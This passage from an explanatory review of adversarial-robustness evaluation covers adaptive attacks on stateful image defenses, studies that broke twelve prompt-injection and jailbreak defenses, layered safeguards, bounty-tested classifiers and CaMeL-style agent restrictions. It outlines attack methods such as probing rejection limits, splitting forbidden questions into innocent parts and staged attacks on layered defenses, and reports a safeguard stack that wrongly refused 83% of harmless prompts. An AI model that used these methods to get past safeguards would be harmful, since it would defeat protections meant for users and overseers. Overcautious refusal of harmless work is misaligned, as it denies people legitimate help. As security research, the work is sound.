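*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) broke Blacklight and three other defenses of this type. Every rejection gives the attacker information about how similar queries can be before the defense rejects them. The paper's method uses early queries to learn this limit, then keeps later queries just different enough to avoid rejection. It raised the success rate of the best attacks from near 0% to nearly 100% on several datasets, with a practical number of queries. The attacker did not have the model's weights or know which defense was running. Feng and colleagues also tried several changes to the defenses, but the attacks still succeeded most of the time.

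They compare this with the white-box defenses whose authors had overstated their robustness because they hadn't tested adaptive attacks properly. The threat model was narrower and more realistic than in 2018, but the mistake was much the same. Blacklight's developers had tested an adaptive attack, but not one that adapted based on the defense's responses.

Work on these defenses has continued. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) proposes a detector that partly randomizes how it compares queries, and tests it against the 2023 attack. After probing the detector, the attack settled on a noise level too low to escape detection. This is better evidence than a fixed list of old attacks would provide, because the 2023 attack adapts to the detector it faces. But Feng and colleagues designed the attack with earlier detectors in mind, and someone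 who studies the new detector may find a different weakness.

### Secrecy and cost

Model weights only partly meet the 2019 guidelines' conditions for an acceptable secret. Such a secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract with queries. A company can train a new model if the old one leaks, but that takes time and money, and the new model may make many of the same mistakes. If the company ships the model inside a product, attackers can recover it, as researchers did in 2016 with Google's filter for phishing pages.

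A company might also hide whether it uses a defense at all. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much this helps against transfer attacks. They ran nine attacks on 181 models, about half of them defended. The table shows the average share of CIFAR-10 images that the target model misclassified.

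| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| Defended | 25.3% | 20.4% |

Attacks work best when the surrogate matches the target. Against a defended model, an attacker who wrongly assumes it is undefended causes an error rate of 14.8% instead of 20.4%, so keeping the defense secret appears to lower the error rate by more than five percentage points.

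But a sensible attacker can assume that there is a defense and choose a defended surrogate without being told, because according to the table, the defender makes fewer errors with a defense than without one, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Fenaux and colleagues use game theory to compare an attacker who knows the defender's choice with one who has to choose at the same time as the defender. Knowing the choice gave the attacker an average advantage of 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, the advantage was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.

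They conclude correctly that concealment benefits the defender, but the benefit is too small to matter much. More usefully, they found that attacks were two to four times as damaging when they could use defended surrogates as well as undefended ones. Researchers often use only undefended surrogates, and those who test a defense for a secret model this way will overestimate it.

Raising the attacker's costs is a more promising aim than keeping the defense's method secret. Grosse and colleagues note that attackers act only if they expect to gain more than they spend. If fooling a filter costs a spammer two dollars and earns one, the filter works, even if an adversarial example exists for every message. Robust accuracy doesn't reflect this cost, because it counts an attack as successful whether it took one query or a million.

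Researchers who claim that a defense makes attacks harder still have to specify which resources the attacker is trying to save. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, from ICML 2026, addresses this problem for defenses meant to stop competitors from training a model on a chatbot's answers. It proposes that authors state how many queries the attacker can send, how much data they have and how they can interact with the system. In its test case, whether a defense counted as effective or broken depended on these assumptions, so two researchers could get the same results and disagree about whether it had failed.

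Estimating the effort needed to break a defense also requires an adaptive attack, because the estimate will be too high if there is an easier attack that nobody has tried. The estimate of three years for Blacklight applied to attackers who waited for the record to reset, and Feng and colleagues found an attack that didn't require waiting. Attacks can also become easier for other reasons. Sitawarin and colleagues based part of their 2023 argument on the machine-learning expertise that a strong attack requires. Two years later, AI agents were breaking about a third of the real image defenses in a benchmark, for a few dollars each.

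## What happened when language-model defenses skipped adaptive testing?

If strict testing held back useful image defenses, a field with looser standards should have produced more defenses that work. Research on language models is close to such a field. Two of the attacks it studies are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon, and prompt injections, which hide an outsider's instructions in text the model reads, such as an email. Ma and colleagues describe a large and fast-growing body of work on injection defenses, most of them tested only against a fixed set of attacks.

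In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, judged adaptive testing of language-model defenses to be worse than testing in the image field had been ten years earlier. Some evaluations only replayed known prompts, and most of the others ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defense.

### Twelve defenses in four families

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses of four kinds. Some add wording to the prompt, for example to mark which text the model should trust. Some train the model on known attacks. Some use a separate filter to screen the model's inputs or outputs. The rest run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

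For each defense, Nasr and colleagues picked the automated attack they thought most likely to work, gave it a large computing budget and checked the successes by hand.

| Approach | Defense | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | 100% |
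| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI Detector | above 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| Filter | Model Armor | above 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | above 80% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an AI agent with tools such as email and messaging. The Data Sentinel figure instead measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task in place of the user's. The MELON figure is for an attacker who knew the defense, but an attacker who didn't still succeeded 76% of the time.

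Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered several models and five defenses, and the participants beat every challenge. On a subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. This comparison favors the humans because only one of hundreds of people had to succeed, but a popular product also faces many attackers.

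The tests used different benchmarks, so these figures can't be used to rank the defenses. They are also a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defense could fail, however long the search took. Ma and colleagues got only 28% of their injections past PIGuard on one agent, compared with 71% in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Ma's attacker had six rounds per target and saw only whether an injection worked, while Nasr's also saw the filter's confidence score.

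Nasr and colleagues concede that filters have some practical value, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. They found no such benefit for the prompting defenses, because the same kinds of attack succeeded with and without them.

At least some of the twelve failed defenses came from researchers who knew about adaptive attacks. David Wagner, who co-wrote the attack papers of 2017 and 2018, helped develop both StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's developers had trained it to withstand adaptive injections and had tested it against some. There had also been a warning earlier in 2025, when, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues got past eight injection defenses, with success rates above 50% against each.

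### Why the old test doesn't carry over

Language-model defenses are harder to test properly than the defenses of 2018 were. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons.

The first is that nobody has a formal definition of harm. An image attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong label, but someone has to decide whether a chatbot's answer would really help a bomb-maker, which is hard for non-experts. Researchers usually leave the decision to another language model. This judge makes mistakes, and an attack that fools the defended model may fool the judge as well. In the extreme case, a defense that used the same judge internally and blocked whatever it flagged would be guaranteed a perfect score.

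Image researchers could also agree on a perturbation bound, but a jailbreak doesn't have to resemble an original, so the attacker can write anything at any length. Automated search is much weaker on text because an attacker can't change separate words and symbols gradually along a gradient, and people still found better attacks than programs did. Companies also update their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat the first team's test.

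Researchers who propose a language-model defense still have a duty to try hard to break it, but the tools that made this manageable for image defenses mostly don't work for language models. Reviewers have no equivalent of AutoAttack to ask for as a minimum. Attack success is also harder to define for jailbreaks than for injections, where a benchmark can check whether the agent sent the forbidden email.

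Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their pessimism. One is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, so slower progress should be expected. Another is that jailbreaks may be easier to defend against than adversarial images, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier has to give the right answer for each picture. They reply that attackers can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, which makes such a rule hard to define and test.

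The third objection is that companies may not need robust models if several imperfect protections make failure rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but worry that their complexity and secrecy prevent proper testing. To the last objection, that newer models are already harder to attack, they reply that this may be true on average, but the worst case has barely improved. They advise separating demonstrations of real dangers, where a loose definition of harm is enough, from scientific work on narrow problems that researchers can define exactly.

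### New defenses after 2025

Some authors now attack their own defenses before anyone else does. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) first broke JBShield, an existing defense that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal signals. Its developers had reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings, but a tailored attack reached 53.4%. Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement that compares signals across several layers of the model, and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing.

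*MINE* (2026) tested its filter for injected text against an attacker who knew the filter's algorithm and settings. The attack succeeded in 4.76% of cases on one set of documents and 23.20% on another. Both papers designed the attacks on their own defenses, and *MINE* reports only one design. A second attempt might succeed much more often, as it did against the randomized detector of 2017.

Recent comparisons between defenses also include adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports both static and adaptive results for seven existing defenses. The ones that did best on static attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups meant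 to keep secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The exception used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for protecting secrets such as passwords, but a program can't search for harmful advice in the same way.

Models without any added defense have become more resistant to prompt injection, though none is safe. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send it 150 queries and 66% at the maximum budget. More capable attacking models also succeeded more often, so an unchanged defense's score can fall from one year to the next.

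### Do layers of safeguards add up?

Companies rarely rely on one protection. The usual argument is that if one filter misses an attack, the next may catch it. This works well if the filters fail on different inputs. Suppose two filters let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of all attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. The share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

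If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through, so the second filter still helps, but far less than it would if the failures were independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tried to measure this on seven safeguards around two older open models. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which harmful requests got an answer. These requests overlapped a good deal between safeguards, but no more than between two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, which may explain most of the overlap. The experiment therefore doesn't support the assumption that the safeguards fail independently, but it doesn't show that they share a technical weakness either.

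Under the main attack, only two of the seven layers measurably lowered the success rate. A guard model that classifies prompts and answers cut it from 74% to 3%, and one other safeguard lowered it to 65%. A second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time. False refusals also accumulated across the layers, and the full stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts.

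An attacker can also plan for all the layers of a defense. *STACK* (2025) notes that nobody had systematically tested layered defenses before, and reports a staged attack that succeeded on 71% of a set of clearly harmful requests.

### Safeguards that companies pay people to attack

The AI company Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers that detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tests these classifiers by offering outsiders bounties on the platform HackerOne for breaking them. In one round it offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that participants spent about 4,720 hours attacking the first version.

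Restricting the test to one kind of harm avoids part of the problem of definition. Red-teamers, who are hired to attack a system, receive a short list of forbidden questions, and a language model grades each answer by how much harmful detail it contains. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

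The old system checked questions and answers separately, and attackers learned to make each look harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced it with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. They then reduced the compute needed by running a very lightweight check on all traffic and the classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

| System | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost of the safeguard |
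|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100% |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of testing, and in a month-long trial on real traffic it flagged only 0.05% of queries. But finding one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts isn't enough to show that it is the most robust of the four systems. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would turn up about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in roughly a million attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so the newer designs as a group are probably more robust.

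Even a large bounty program can miss jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Government testers also report both progress and failure. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes for one generation of models to several hours for the next, an increase of about 40 times. The team still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads that red team, attributes the gains to engineering investment and found that more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak. Protection also varied by topic, with jailbreaks taking five hours for questions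 about biological weapons and ten minutes for other harmful content. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and by May its team had gotten hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, as reported in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

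Hours of expert work are more informative to a company than a yes-or-no verdict, but they are harder to compare. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found that organizations differ in their threat models, how many attempts they allow and who judges success. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5 against injections, increasing the number of attempts from one to ten raised the attack success rate from 4.7% to 33.6%, and a hundred attempts raised it to 63.0%.

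Companies and critics can disagree about whether a defense has been broken. Shortly after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claim that the model had been jailbroken. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and writes that no agreed framework exists.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Some researchers have stopped trying to make the model recognize malicious text. They assume that injections will sometimes fool it, and restrict what can happen next. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti, Carlini, Tramèr and others proposed in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email:

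1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the address, send the report.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks a security policy before each action.

If Bob's email contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, the second model may follow it, but the files are safe because the program has no step that deletes files. An attacker can still make the second model return the wrong address, so the policy has to stop the report from being sent there.

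CaMeL's developers reported no successful injections within their threat model on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as much text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL doesn't stop an injected document from producing a misleading summary, and that its developers demonstrated two ways for information to leak indirectly.

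This resembles the earlier turn to certified image defenses. CaMeL fixes the sequence of actions in advance, so part of its protection holds however cleverly the attacker writes, much as a randomized-smoothing certificate holds whatever the base classifier does. CaMeL also covers far more than an image certificate, which protects only against tiny changes, because a malicious email can be any length and say anything. The idea came before the wave of broken defenses, as certification did. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, and CaMeL appeared months before the twelve-defense study.

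In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defenses overall, but it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most on four of five agents. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff. Attacks succeeded in 2.5% of cases with CaMeL and 17.5% with no defense, but CaMeL's utility score was only 27.5%. With PromptArmor, a filter, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases and the utility score was 90%.

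Planning in advance is hardest when the user leaves the decisions to the agent, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. Attacks on filters also succeed most often on such tasks, because an injection can pass for an ordinary item on the list. Ma and colleagues found that Progent, which limits an agent's actions, and two similar designs kept attack success at or below 11% even on these tasks, partly by blocking the agent from changing anything.

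An agent that operates a computer through its screen is another difficult case because it normally looks at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for what the agent might encounter. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add new actions to the plan, but they could still use a deceptive screen to steer the agent into a harmful branch, such as one where it clicked on an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice.

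Results also depend on how well a design suits the agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted two of these designs to agents that type free-form commands. A control modeled on CaMeL did not measurably improve security, and Progent cut the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. These findings apply to the adapted versions, not necessarily to the originals.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested most such designs mainly on fixed attacks, the method that had made the earlier defenses look strong. They ran an adaptive attack on Progent, using a small open model as the agent. The standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time against Progent. An adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is a warning sign, and they acknowledge that theirs may have been weak. A guarantee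 about an agent's plan doesn't depend on such tests, but researchers still need them to evaluate the policies and models around the plan.

### More defenses, or only more papers?

The twelve-defense study is evidence against the idea that lenient standards lead to robust defenses. The defenses it tested were well known and covered the main approaches, and none withstood a determined attacker. But the language-model field differs from the image field in more than its standards, and three of the other differences could produce much the same result.

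Commercial demand is one explanation for the number of new defenses. Companies had chatbots and agents to protect, so they would have paid for defenses however strict peer review was. At least three of the twelve defenses came from companies: Google's Model Armor, Meta's PromptGuard and a detector from Protect AI. The number of new defenses is therefore weak evidence of what lenient reviewing encouraged.

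Another explanation is that automated attacks on language models were weak. Researchers with a jailbreak defense in 2024 had nothing comparable to AutoAttack, which could test an image defense overnight, and they had no budget for 500 human attackers. Some of what looks like low standards was therefore a lack of tools. Adaptive tests spread in 2026, once language models could write the attacks, which fits this explanation, although the embarrassment of October 2025 would have had a similar effect.

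Defending language models is also harder than defending image classifiers. Eight years of strict testing have brought image classifiers to about 75% robust accuracy on tiny photographs, against an attacker who may change them only slightly. Stricter reviewers would probably not have produced a filter that stops every malicious sentence, but they might have exposed the false claims before anyone relied on them.

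The comparison supports the view that skipping adaptive tests leads to inflated claims, and provides no evidence that skipping them leads to more robust defenses. It can't show how many good ideas stricter standards would have discouraged. To find that out, researchers would have to take language-model defenses published with and without serious adaptive tests, attack both groups equally hard and compare their robustness.

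One case does favor the critics of strict standards. Filters did badly in the twelve-defense study, and a reviewer who had seen those results might have rejected the next filter without considering its merits. Yet Anthropic's classifiers are also filters, and they now take skilled attackers many hours to break. Anthropic achieved this by paying people to break each version and redesigning the system based on what they found.
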